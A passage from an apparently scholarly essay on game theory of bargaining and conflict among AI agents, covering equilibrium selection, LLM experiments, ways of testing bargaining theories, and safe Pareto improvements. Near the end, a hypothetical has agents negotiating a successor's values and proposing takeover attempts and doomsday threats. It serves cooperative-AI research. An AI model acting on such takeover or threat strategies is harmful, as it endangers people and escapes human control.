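The theorem also concerns what the players can predict, and an outside observer may still find regularities. Foster and Young give the example of fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the other will choose heads as often as in the past and plays the best response. In matching pennies, the players' long-run averages approach the equilibrium, even though neither ever intends to randomise. An observer could therefore forecast well how often A would win without knowing what A would do tomorrow. The theorem assumes that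 players learn only from actions, so it does not cover agents that can read each other's code.

Perfect rationality is also part of the difficulty. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, Foster and Young consider players who form a hypothesis about their opponent, test it against recent play and adopt another if it fails. Their strategies are only nearly the best given their hypothesis. This small departure from rationality means they need not be exactly indifferent between actions. If their tests are strict enough, they play close to equilibrium most of the time.

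### Agents that sample a hypothesis

Large language models are not perfectly rational in Foster and Young's sense either. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) models them as agents that update their beliefs about the other agent's strategy, draw one strategy at random according to those beliefs, and play a best response to it.

The agent loses little by doing this once it is fairly sure. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, its expected loss is at most the chance that two separate draws would differ. If it gives 90% to one strategy and 10% to another, two draws would differ 18% of the time, so its expected loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, the limit is about 0.02.

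Kang proves that such agents eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, without any special training. The proof assumes that each agent chooses among finitely many hypotheses about the other, and that one of them is the other's true strategy. It also assumes that the evidence eventually rules out every hypothesis that would call for a different response, that the agents follow the plans they select, and that the game passes Norman's test. Assuming that the true strategy is among the hypotheses is a strong form of the grain of truth, so the theorem does not show that independently developed agents would have a grain of truth. It also does not specify which equilibrium the agents approach or how long they take.

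Kang then had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play five games for at least 200 rounds. One version chose its action directly, another predicted the other player's next action before choosing, and a third sampled a strategy and planned ahead. In some runs, the prompt described a particular cooperative equilibrium and told the model to expect the other player to follow it. The table shows how often play matched an equilibrium in rounds 190 to 200.

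| | Chooses directly | Predicts next action | Samples and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the equilibria that Kang counted | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| The cooperative equilibrium in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same, with payoffs learned from noisy experience | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The players easily reached some equilibrium, but they needed planning and a prompt that made a particular cooperative equilibrium stand out to reach that one. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as successes in the first row. The prompt therefore selected the equilibrium, and Kang acknowledges this by describing its purpose as reducing uncertainty about the opponent. The players were also copies of one model with the same list of possible strategies, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents from rival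 developers.

### How conventions arise and change

When agents keep meeting new partners, they learn how the population generally behaves rather than how one opponent does, and this can turn one equilibrium into a convention. The usual model is the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that do better than average become more common. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* explains that these dynamics also describe the average behaviour of several kinds of imitation and reinforcement learning, so they are relevant to AI training.

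In games with several stable states, the outcome depends on the starting point. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, everyone ends up hunting stag if more than two thirds of the population do so initially, and hare if fewer do. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing the initial share as well as the payoffs.

The outcome can also depend on whether the agents form one population or two. In one version of Chicken, two players who hold firm get −1 each, two who yield get 1 each, and a player who holds firm against one who yields gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A single population settles where half its members hold firm, so a quarter of all meetings are collisions, in which both players hold firm. If two populations instead meet only each other and adapt at the same speed, this mixture is unstable. The population that starts out with more members who hold firm ends up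 always holding firm, while the other learns to yield. The collisions stop, but one population then gets 2 from every meeting and the other gets 0, the most unequal division the game allows.

These models have no random mistakes, so a convention never changes once everyone follows it. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added occasional mistakes and found that they greatly reduce the number of long-run outcomes. Peyton Young independently reached a similar result the same year. In symmetric games with two actions per player and two possible conventions, rare mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

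The selection depends on how many mistakes it takes to overturn each convention. Suppose 30 hunters each do what would have been best against the previous round's choices. If all of them hunt stag, 10 must hunt hare by mistake in the same round before hare becomes as good a choice as stag. If all of them hunt hare, 20 must hunt stag by mistake. When each hunter errs independently 1% of the time, 20 mistakes in the same round are about 10²⁰ times less likely than 10. Over a long enough period, the group therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

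That period can be extremely long. At the same error rate, 10 or more of the 30 hunters make a mistake in the same round only about once in four trillion rounds. A group that starts by hunting stag would keep doing so for longer than any human society has existed, whatever the long-run theory predicts. Software agents interacting a million times a second would play four trillion rounds in under seven weeks, but a group of 300 would need 100 simultaneous mistakes, which are far rarer. In large populations, the starting point may therefore matter more than the eventual equilibrium.

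The selection results assume that mistakes are about equally likely whichever convention is in force. Suppose instead that hunters err 1% of the time when hare is the convention, but less than once in 10,000 rounds when stag is. The ten mistakes needed to abandon stag are then less likely than the 20 needed to abandon hare, so the group spends most of its time hunting stag. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) proves in general that, with suitably chosen small mistake rates, the long-run outcome can be close to any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes. Which convention prevails therefore depends on the pattern of mistakes, which the payoffs alone do not determine.

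Some patterns of mistakes are more plausible than others. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull replied in 1998 that people take more care when they have more to lose from a mistake. A hunter has more to lose by straying from the hare convention than from the stag convention, so this care would make the hare convention even harder to overturn. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) traces this result to players' attention to what they would lose, rather than to the effort of taking care. An agent that experimented to find better conventions might show the opposite pattern, deviating more often from the hare convention than from the stag convention.

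Even with equal mistake rates, these theories often can't predict how a dispute over division will be settled. The two conventions in Bach or Stravinsky mirror each other, so neither is harder to overturn. The theories also apply only when agents have many encounters with many partners. A few superintelligent agents that met once to divide a large resource would not interact long enough for mistakes to select a convention.

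### Agents trained apart

If agents have no time to learn from each other, their behaviour depends on what they learned beforehand. Clifton models this as a learning game in which AI developers each choose a learning algorithm, which determines how their agent responds to everything it will ever observe. Each developer's payoff is its agent's long-run reward. A set of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if no developer would gain by changing only its own algorithm.

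Moving the choice back to the developers still leaves many equilibria, including ones based on different ideas of fairness, because an algorithm can reward and punish other agents over time. Clifton illustrates this with a repeated game of Chicken with unequal payoffs, where either of two arrangements could seem fair to a developer. If the players take strict turns at yielding, they average 1.75 and 0.5. If they want equal payoffs, they must play one of the two outcomes twelve times for every seven times they play the other.

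Clifton imagines two teams that each train a population of agents until it settles on a stable and reasonable way of sharing. The agents may do very well against members of their own population but terribly against members of the other. This can happen even though both populations have learned well, in the sense that each plays an equilibrium strategy.

Agents trained separately can fail to coordinate even if their developers agree about fairness. Suppose two teams train agents to play fight or relinquish by taking turns, so that they share equally, and to fight forever after any deviation. In one population, the agent with the lower serial number fights first, and in the other, the agent with the higher number does. When agents from different populations meet, they either both fight or both relinquish in the first round. Each treats this as a deviation and fights from then on. Testing either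 population alone would not reveal the problem.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues trained small reinforcement-learning agents to cooperate according to a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the group. Some agents aimed for the largest total payoff, while others also tried to avoid inequality. Agents with different welfare functions often failed to cooperate because each punished behaviour that the other considered fair. Agents that could accept more than one welfare function cooperated much more, but they were easier to exploit because an opponent could insist on whichever one favoured it.

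Those agents knew nothing beyond their training games, whereas language models learn from much of the same human text. Language models can also form new conventions among themselves. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in large language model populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired language-model agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. The agents remembered only their recent encounters, yet whole populations came to use a single name. Populations settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them. Small groups of agents that always used a different name could also overturn an established convention if they had enough members.

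This makes the outcome partly predictable, but only by studying the population as a whole, because testing individual agents would have missed the bias. The players in this experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another, unlike agents dividing a resource. Kang's experiments include conflicts of interest, but only between copies of one model. Neither study tests what happens when populations with different established conventions have to share something valuable.

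### Knowing one's partner

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Clifton's post that the problem is really uncertainty about one's partner. If developers could fully coordinate, they could deploy a single agent, or two agents that were sure to play the same equilibrium. Even if only one agent knew its partner, the outcome should be fairly good. Shah preferred this description because talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that assume optimal agents and may fail with real ones.

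He is right about partners whose behaviour is already fixed. In the serial-number example, an agent that knew the other's rule could yield in the first round and then take turns without fighting. But as in a commitment race, the agent that does not adapt has the advantage, which gives developers a reason to build stubborn agents.

The problem is harder when both agents adapt, because each needs to know how the other will respond to its actions, and that depends on how the other expects it to respond. Even if they knew each other's payoffs, intelligence and training data, several sets of expectations could still be consistent. Clifton replied that an agent's optimal strategy depends on what the others do, so something has to select the equilibrium. Another commenter noted that agents can know a lot about their partners and still fail to coordinate.

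Knowledge about partners may nevertheless be easier to get than the theory suggests. Early discussions of superintelligence often assumed we could know only that the agents were rational. Some people now argue that such agents will probably descend from present-day language models, and that we already know a good deal about how developers train those. We can study which ways of bargaining a training method rewards, and which an agent might then use without much reflection. For example, a system trained mainly on cooperative trade might look for mutual gains where one trained on hostile contests would look for weaknesses to exploit.

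Training may matter even for very capable agents, because the rival bargaining solutions are each consistent with plausible principles, and agents that reflect may continue to prefer the one they started with. The usual objection is that a superintelligence would reconsider its acquired habits and work out for itself the best way to bargain. This would weaken the argument considerably if reflection led all agents to the same answer.

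Knowing how an agent was trained is less useful for predicting how it will bargain if small details of the training change the result. A developer could test this by training the same system several times from different random starting points and checking whether it always learned to divide a resource the same way. If it did, the training method would be useful evidence about the system's successors. If the division changed from run to run, an observer would have to examine the particular agent, because even a complete description of its training method would not be enough.

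## What theories of bargaining can be tested on

The most obvious obstacle to testing theories of how superintelligent agents would bargain is that there are no such agents to examine yet. Two more obstacles would remain even if there were. Many theories predict a set of outcomes instead of one, which makes it harder to say what evidence would count against them. Different accounts of what an agent wants or expects can also predict exactly the same behaviour, so even a very long record of that behaviour may not show which account is right.

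Waiting for superintelligent agents will solve only one of these problems. A theory that permits every outcome will be just as hard to test once they exist, but a better experiment might distinguish two rival explanations today.

### Today's agents as stand-ins

Researchers can already study how AI systems bargain, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys some of the results. Pricing algorithms that compete repeatedly often learn to charge more than the competitive price, and there is evidence that this happened at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. In one experiment, language models bargained roughly as Rubinstein's theory predicts, and in another, some AI agents got much better deals than others.

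Hadfield and Koh doubt that such findings will hold for later systems. The best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on a test of strategic reasoning, which is weak evidence of how well the models of 2026 reason. They also note that few evaluations involve several agents, and that there is little research on whether AI systems have stable beliefs, let alone beliefs about one another's beliefs.

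Researchers could partly address this by writing down what a claim based on earlier models implies for the next generation, then testing it on that generation. A claim that held for several generations would deserve more trust than one that had only fitted the models it was based on. The step from the best available agents to superintelligent ones would still be untested, and it might be the largest.

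### How to refute a prediction of many outcomes

A theory that allows many outcomes usually still rules some out, and which ones it rules out can depend on things an experimenter controls. In repeated fight or relinquish, for example, permanent fighting is the only equilibrium outcome if δ is below 1/4. Suppose an experimenter continues the game after each round with a probability of 20%, so that δ is 0.2. If experienced players kept taking turns, that would be evidence against the theory, whereas the same behaviour would be consistent with it if the probability were 50%.

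If players took turns at 20%, this would show that at least one of several assumptions is wrong, but not which one. It could be the assumption that the payoffs describe everything they care about, since the players might dislike leaving each other with nothing. But most tests in economics have this limitation, including tests of theories that predict a single outcome.

Economists can also put an upper bound on the probability of a bad outcome without knowing which equilibrium will occur. *Robust predictions in dynamic policy games* (2024) calculates bounds on the probability of a government debt crisis, given what has happened so far, that hold across all subgame-perfect equilibria. If crises were much more common than the upper bound, no choice of equilibrium could explain them. For conflict at the start of repeated fight or relinquish, the upper bound would be 1, because permanent fighting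 is always an equilibrium of that game. The approach could be more useful in games where the worst equilibria involve only occasional conflict.

### Estimating a game without selecting an equilibrium

Economists who study real markets often have to estimate the payoffs of a game with several equilibria. Many used to add assumptions that removed the multiplicity. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, showed that such assumptions are sometimes unnecessary.

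In a simplified example, two airlines each decide whether to serve a route. Each airline's profit from serving it alone is equally likely to be anything from −$1 million to $3 million, independently of the other's, and a competitor would reduce that profit by $1 million. An airline that would make more than $1 million alone enters whatever the other does, and one that would lose money alone stays out. An airline in between wants to enter only if the other does not. On one route in 16, both airlines are in between, and there are two equilibria, with a different airline serving the route in each.

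| Who serves the route | Predicted share of routes |
|---|---|
| Both airlines | 25% |
| Neither | 6.25% |
| Only airline 1 | 31.25% to 37.5% |
| Only airline 2 | 31.25% to 37.5% |

The ranges cover every way of selecting an equilibrium, from always favouring airline 1 to always favouring airline 2. If airline 1 turned out to be the only airline on half the routes, the model would be wrong whatever the selection rule.

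An economist can also work backwards from the data to the payoffs. Suppose the harm done by a competitor is unknown. The share of routes that both airlines serve depends on this harm but not on equilibrium selection, so a share of 25% would imply that the harm is $1 million. Tamer proved that, under suitable conditions, economists can identify the parameters of a two-player model of this kind.

With more players, the data usually narrow each parameter only to a range. In *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) studied 2,742 pairs of US airports. They compared the observed frequencies with the bounds and kept every parameter value they could not reject. When the model let airlines affect their rivals to different degrees, 95% of markets had several equilibria that differed in which airlines entered, and 52% had equilibria that differed in how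 many entered. The estimates still showed that every type of airline deterred its rivals. On the model's scale, the effect of American Airlines was between −10.9 and −8.8, and that of small low-cost airlines was between −19.6 and −14.6.

Ciliberto and Tamer also used a version of the model to predict the effect of Congress repealing a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field. They estimated that the share of the airport's possible markets without any service would fall by about 64%. After a partial repeal in 2006, Southwest began offering connections to 43 cities outside the area the law had allowed, which fits the prediction but doesn't test it precisely. Individual markets were much harder to predict, and the airlines actually present matched one of the model's equilibria in only about a third of them.

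The method needs many comparable encounters, which are easier to get from AI agents than from airlines or states. An experimenter could run thousands of negotiations with slightly different payoffs and estimate the agents' preferences without first specifying how they select an equilibrium. But the method assumes that the agents are playing some equilibrium, so its estimates could be wrong if agents from rival developers were miscoordinating.

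### What repeated-game experiments establish

The best evidence on how people play games with many equilibria comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. After each round, the game continued with a known probability, which serves as δ.

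They put the payoffs on a common scale. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g and leaves the cooperator with −ℓ, so g is the temptation to defect and ℓ is the cost of trusting the wrong person. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome if

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Cooperation is also called risk dominant here if it is worthwhile for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until someone defects. This requires a higher δ, at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). The table shows how many subjects cooperated in the first round of a repeated game, depending on how many such games they had played.

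| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium outcome | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is also risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The first row is a success for the theory, because experienced subjects could have kept cooperating where the theory predicts they won't. The second row shows the limits of that success, because the theory allows both cooperation and defection there, and about half the subjects choose each.

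The chance of another round affects cooperation more as people gain experience. With g and ℓ both at 0.5, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising that chance from about 10% to about 90% increases cooperation by 14 percentage points in the first repeated game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found only a modest effect, probably because their subjects played just one repeated game under each set of conditions. If AI agents also need practice before they respond strongly to the chance of future rounds, the theory will be least reliable for first encounters.

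The cost of misplaced trust, ℓ, affects behaviour too, although it does not appear in the equilibrium condition. A player should cooperate only if the chance that the other will do so is above

ℓ(1 − δ) / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

Cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome in all three of the following games, but the confidence it requires is very different.

| δ | g | ℓ | Confidence needed to cooperate | Subjects who cooperated in the seventh game |
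|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5% | 86% |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 35% | About a third |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 80% | Almost none |

Dal Bó and Fréchette see this pattern as an empirical solution to the problem of multiple equilibria. The pattern describes how people behave and doesn't follow from their rationality, so researchers would have to check it again for each new kind of agent. It also concerns whether players reach a good outcome, not how they divide one, since mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff.

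### When two explanations fit all the data

Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour may not reveal how they will behave in a different situation. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, illustrates this with an ultimatum game in which the responder regards any offer below 40% of the money as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer of s is worth s − F to the responder, where F measures how much they dislike unfair treatment. Rejecting it is worth I, the future benefit they expect from a reputation for rejecting such offers. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if s is greater than F + I.

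Suppose the responder's behaviour could be explained by either a fairness model, in which F is 0.15 and I is 0.05, or a reputation model, in which those values are swapped. The sum is 0.2 either way, so both models predict that the responder will reject offers below 20% and accept offers above it. Because their predictions are identical, an observer who starts out 90% sure of the reputation model will still be 90% sure after watching a million games.

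This observer must now make the responder an offer in a game that both know will not be repeated. A reputation is useless here, so F matters and I does not.

| Offer | Response if the fairness model is right | Response if the reputation model is right | Proposer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 5% | Reject | Accept | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Just above 15% | Accept | Accept | 0.85 |

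The proposer offers about 5%. If the fairness model is right, the responder rejects the offer and both get nothing, even though the proposer has made the best use of unlimited data.

Clifton acknowledges choosing the prior to produce a bad result. The proposer makes the low offer only if it gives the reputation model a probability above about 89%, and even at 90% it expects to gain just 0.5% of the money from it. Slight risk aversion would prevent the mistake. The example shows that conflict can persist despite any amount of data of the wrong kind, but it doesn't show that this would happen often.

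In principle, a single offer of 10% would distinguish the two models, provided the responder knows the game will not be repeated. The responder would refuse the offer under the fairness model and accept it under the reputation model. The earlier data could not distinguish them because both motives were present in every game the observer saw.

Such a test works only if the responder believes that nothing it does will affect later encounters. Developers can delete an AI agent's memory after a test, but the agent may suspect that the developers will keep the results or show them to future opponents. It would then have a reputation to protect. Clifton also points out that agents sometimes choose their actions to stop others from working out their private information. When agents model one another's models, there are more possible explanations for their behavior to rule out.

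High prices set by pricing algorithms are similarly hard to interpret. The algorithms may have learned to punish anyone who undercuts them, as in a folk theorem, or they may never have properly tried lower prices. Hadfield and Koh cite work in which prices moved towards the competitive level when the algorithms were forced to explore more, which favours the second explanation. Experiments that change how the algorithms learn could help distinguish the two explanations where price records alone might not.

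### Are the causes of war observable in advance?

Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that scholars now understand war as a failure of bargaining. Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer to fighting, and a theory of war has to explain why they did not reach it. In an influential 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon argued that they may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it.

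*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that anything both sides know about their strength or resolve will affect the terms they agree on, but cannot explain why they fail to agree. War must therefore result from something at least one side did not know. If the governments involved could not observe it beforehand, outside researchers probably could not either.

Gartzke compares a state to an archer who allows for the wind and so misses only because of things he could not foresee. Researchers may be able to identify pairs of states that have nothing to fight over or no means of fighting. But among states that might fight, Gartzke argues, predictions of which crises will become wars would be about as accurate as a coin toss.

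The argument holds even when the equilibrium is unique. In Gartzke's example, states A and B bargain over $100, and each has a 50% chance of winning a war. A demands a share, and B accepts or fights. War would cost A $20. B knows its own cost of war, but A knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to some maximum. If A demands more than $50, B accepts only if war would cost B at least the amount above $50. A has a single best demand but cannot tell whether B will fight.

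Gartzke calculated that the chance of war in this example was 50%. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected the calculation, which had ignored how A's own cost of war affects its demand. If that cost is a and B's highest possible cost is C, the chance of war is 1/2 − a/(2C), provided a is no greater than C.

| Cost of war to A | Highest possible cost to B | A's demand | Chance of war |
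|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $75 | 50% |
| $10 | $50 | $70 | 40% |
| $20 | $50 | $65 | 30% |
| $40 | $50 | $55 | 10% |

The correction makes the theory more informative but harder to test. An observer who knew the costs could predict that some crises were more dangerous than others. But states do not publish these costs, and unless researchers can measure them, they cannot tell whether finding that 30% of crises lead to war supports the theory. Coletta and Gartzke add that the two costs may vary together, which makes even simple comparisons unreliable.

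*A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (Kenkel and Ramsay, 2016) proposes estimating states' hidden strength and costs of fighting by treating them as functions of observable characteristics and fitting a bargaining model that assumes the states are in equilibrium. The accuracy of the estimates therefore depends on the accuracy of the model.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, look instead for predictions that hold in every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure. When countries are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, a country with higher costs is never more likely to fight than it would be with lower ones. In this case, some procedures also avoid war entirely. When countries are uncertain about their relative strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure that relies on voluntary agreement carries some risk of war. Testing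 these predictions doesn't require a theory of equilibrium selection, but it does require knowing the costs or strengths.

Researchers could often test theories of bargaining on AI agents. An experimenter can assign each agent its cost of conflict, hide it from the other agent and see whether the predicted pattern appears. Gartzke accepts that tests are possible where researchers know something the participants do not, but doubts that this will often be true of governments. A developer with access to both AI agents is in a much better position. But if the agents could see the same information, they would use it in bargaining, and some of the conflicts the developer predicted would not happen.

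Gartzke also assumes that each side's beliefs are right on average. This is reasonable for states with long experience of one another but doubtful for agents that have never met. In the serial-number example, an observer who knew both populations' rules could predict with certainty that agents from different populations would end up fighting forever, even though neither agent expected it. Gartzke considers commitment a rare cause of war between states, but an outsider might also be able to observe this cause in AI agents, since their design may show whether they can bind themselves irrevocably.

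### Claims about AI conflict that are testable now, later or never

Researchers can already use existing agents to test some claims about how AI systems would divide resources or come into conflict. They can test whether agents fight less when conflict is more damaging, whether they cooperate more when another round is likely, and whether agents from rival developers fail to agree where copies of the same agent succeed. They can also test whether an agent rejects low offers out of principle or to protect its reputation.

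Whether the same patterns hold for superintelligent agents can't be tested until such agents exist. Their developers could then let them bargain over something small before anything important. But rival developers would have a reason to refuse, because a test that revealed how much an agent would concede would help its opponent. The agents might also behave differently when the stakes were low or when they suspected a test.

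Some claims may never be testable. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of war between two particular agents, neither war nor peace will show that the forecast was wrong. We can judge forecasters by their record over many encounters, but there may be only one encounter in which superintelligent agents divide most of the available resources. Claims about perfectly rational agents are also hard to test, because a defender can always say that an agent that behaved differently was not perfectly rational. Weinstein and Yildiz's results also imply that no finite set of measurements of the agents' beliefs could confirm a prediction that depends on a refinement. No outcome could refute the claim that superintelligent agents might fight, since even permanent peace is consistent with it.

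## Recommendations that do not depend on which equilibrium occurs

Anyone who tries to prevent conflict between AI systems needs some way of knowing whether their work helps. A sceptic can argue that this is impossible if nobody can predict how superintelligent agents will bargain. Developers who change how an AI bargains may get no feedback until a single decisive encounter, when it is too late to correct a mistake.

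Suppose agents A and B each demand a share of a resource worth 10, without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise they fight, and each gets −20. A's developers consider lowering its demand from 6 to 5. If B demands 5, this prevents a fight. If B demands 4, there would have been no fight anyway, and A gets 1 less. If B's developers hear of the change and overreact by raising B's demand from 4 to 6, the change causes a fight.

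MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, raises a similar doubt about AI safety work in general. S-risks are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, which conflict between AIs could cause. Work that reduces some of these risks may also make human extinction less likely. But some futures in which AI wipes out humanity would contain little suffering, for example because a single AI has taken over and has no one to fight. So it is hard to tell whether a given piece of work reduces s-risks on balance.

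We can sometimes judge an intervention by comparing results with and without it, even if we can't predict the outcome, as the sceptic assumes we must. If A's developers could make fights less damaging without affecting either side's demands, A and B would both be at least as well off, whatever those demands were. But agents who expect a milder fight have less reason to avoid one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

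Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for safe Pareto improvements in games where people leave the bargaining to representatives, which could be AI systems. The people trust their representatives' abilities but cannot assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. By default, each person tells their representative to play the game as well as it can. A safe Pareto improvement is a different set of instructions that guarantees each person at least as much as the default would have given them, however the representatives play.

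In the division of 10, the owners of A and B could agree on a substitute for fighting, such as leaving the resource unused, which gives each of them 0. They then tell their representatives to use the substitute wherever they would have fought, but to treat it as worth −20. The representatives face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. The owners get what they would have got anyway if the demands are compatible, and 0 each instead of −20 if the demands clash.

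This argument doesn't depend on which demands the representatives make, but it needs assumptions about how they play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) mentions two typical ones: strictly dominated strategies can be iteratively removed, and representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. Isomorphic games have the same structure and differ only in details such as the names of the actions.

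The second assumption is stronger than it looks. In one version of Schelling's coin question, players win by naming the same side, and in the other they win by naming different sides. The two versions are isomorphic, yet people find one much easier than the other. Representatives might likewise make different demands in a fight and in its substitute if they noticed different things about the two. The owners could reduce this risk by describing the fight and its substitute as similarly as possible.

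The representatives' commitments must also be credible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can check by observing how the game went. Such promises could help when agents cannot inspect each other's code.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives two main examples of safe Pareto improvements. One is simulated conflict, in which agents bargain as they otherwise would but, if they fail to agree, simulate a war and honour the result. The other is a surrogate goal, which an agent gives its successor to deflect threats.

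Suppose an AI expects others to threaten its power stations. It could build a successor that cares slightly more about keeping a worthless file than about keeping the power stations, and that gives in to threats against the file as readily as the original would have given in to threats against the power stations. If deleting the file is also slightly easier than attacking a power station, a threatener will threaten the file instead. The threatener gets as much as before when the successor gives in. When the successor refuses, the only loss is a file that the original AI did not care about.

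### Programs that renegotiate

Even when a change would benefit every agent, some agents may have no reason to adopt it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when agents would adopt such a change. Players in this setting submit programs that can read each other, as in Tennenholtz's model. Each player submits the program that does best given its beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs can be wrong, and the paper doesn't assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium.

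In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. The first assistant's owner gets 3 from slot 1, the second's gets 3 from slot 2, and each gets 1 from any other slot. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. As in Bach or Stravinsky, this may happen because each assistant insists on its favourite slot, expecting the other to give way.

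A renegotiation program contains a default program, which the player would otherwise have submitted, and a proposal for improving on bad outcomes.

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

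Both assistants could propose slot 3 as a fallback when their defaults choose different slots. Each would still begin by insisting on its favourite, but a clash would give both owners 1 instead of 0.

The improved outcome can still involve fighting. DiGiovanni imagines two agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if the demands are incompatible, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Either agent may still lose everything it wanted, but both prefer this fight to the original outcome.

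When players renegotiate, they get a result at least as good as the default if their proposals match, and the default if they don't. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if a player is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, it weakly prefers some renegotiation program to its default, meaning that it expects to do at least as well with that program.

But the proposals have to match. After a clash over the 10, A and B would each most like to fall back on a division that gives them everything. If each proposes its favourite, the programs go back to fighting. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem, and it is much the same problem that the agents failed to solve in the first place.

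### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. They define the Pareto meet minimum as the payoffs when each player gets its lowest payoff from any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the division of 10, the efficient outcomes run from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0), and a player also gets 0 by conceding everything. In the meeting example, the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1).

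To reach it, each program lists several acceptable fallbacks instead of one. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks a shared fallback, but never one that is worse for both players than another shared fallback. After a clash over the 10, A adds every fallback that gives A at least 0 and B exactly 0. B adds every fallback that gives B at least 0 and A exactly 0. Both lists then include (0, 0), so the agents no longer have to fight even if they share no other fallback.

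A offers B no more than 0 because a better offer might give B a reason to remove A's favourite fallbacks from its own list. If A's list also included (5, 5), B could make (5, 5) more likely by doing this. B can't gain in this way from a fallback that gives it only what it would get by conceding everything.

The lists must also depend on the other program, because a fallback that helps against one opponent can hurt against another. Suppose A and B would otherwise renegotiate to an outcome worth 4 to A and −5 to B. If A's list always included (0, 0), the rule might pick that instead, and A would get 0 instead of 4. Against this opponent, A should add only fallbacks that give A at least 4 and B exactly 0.

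Under certain assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player weakly prefers to extend its list like this, whatever program it started with. If both do so, each gets at least its payoff in the Pareto meet minimum. A player may expect to do equally well without the extra fallbacks, so this guarantee also requires players to choose the longer list when indifferent.

| A's demand | B's demand | Payoffs without renegotiation | Payoffs if both extend their lists |
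|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| 8 | 6 | −20, −20 | At least 0 each |
| 10 | 10 | −20, −20 | At least 0 each |

A fight leaves the two agents with −40 in total, compared with 10 if they agree. The guarantee recovers at least 40 of the 50 they would lose, but it has no effect on how they divide the 10 when their demands are compatible.

The bound is also tight. In any game where the players' interests partly conflict, some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions leave them with no more than the Pareto meet minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly. Suppose A is nearly sure that B will accept a fallback that gives A all 10. Adding (5, 5) to A's list would then mainly create a risk that the rule picks it instead, so A leaves it out. If B is equally optimistic, (0, 0) may be the best fallback they share, in which case they waste the whole resource.

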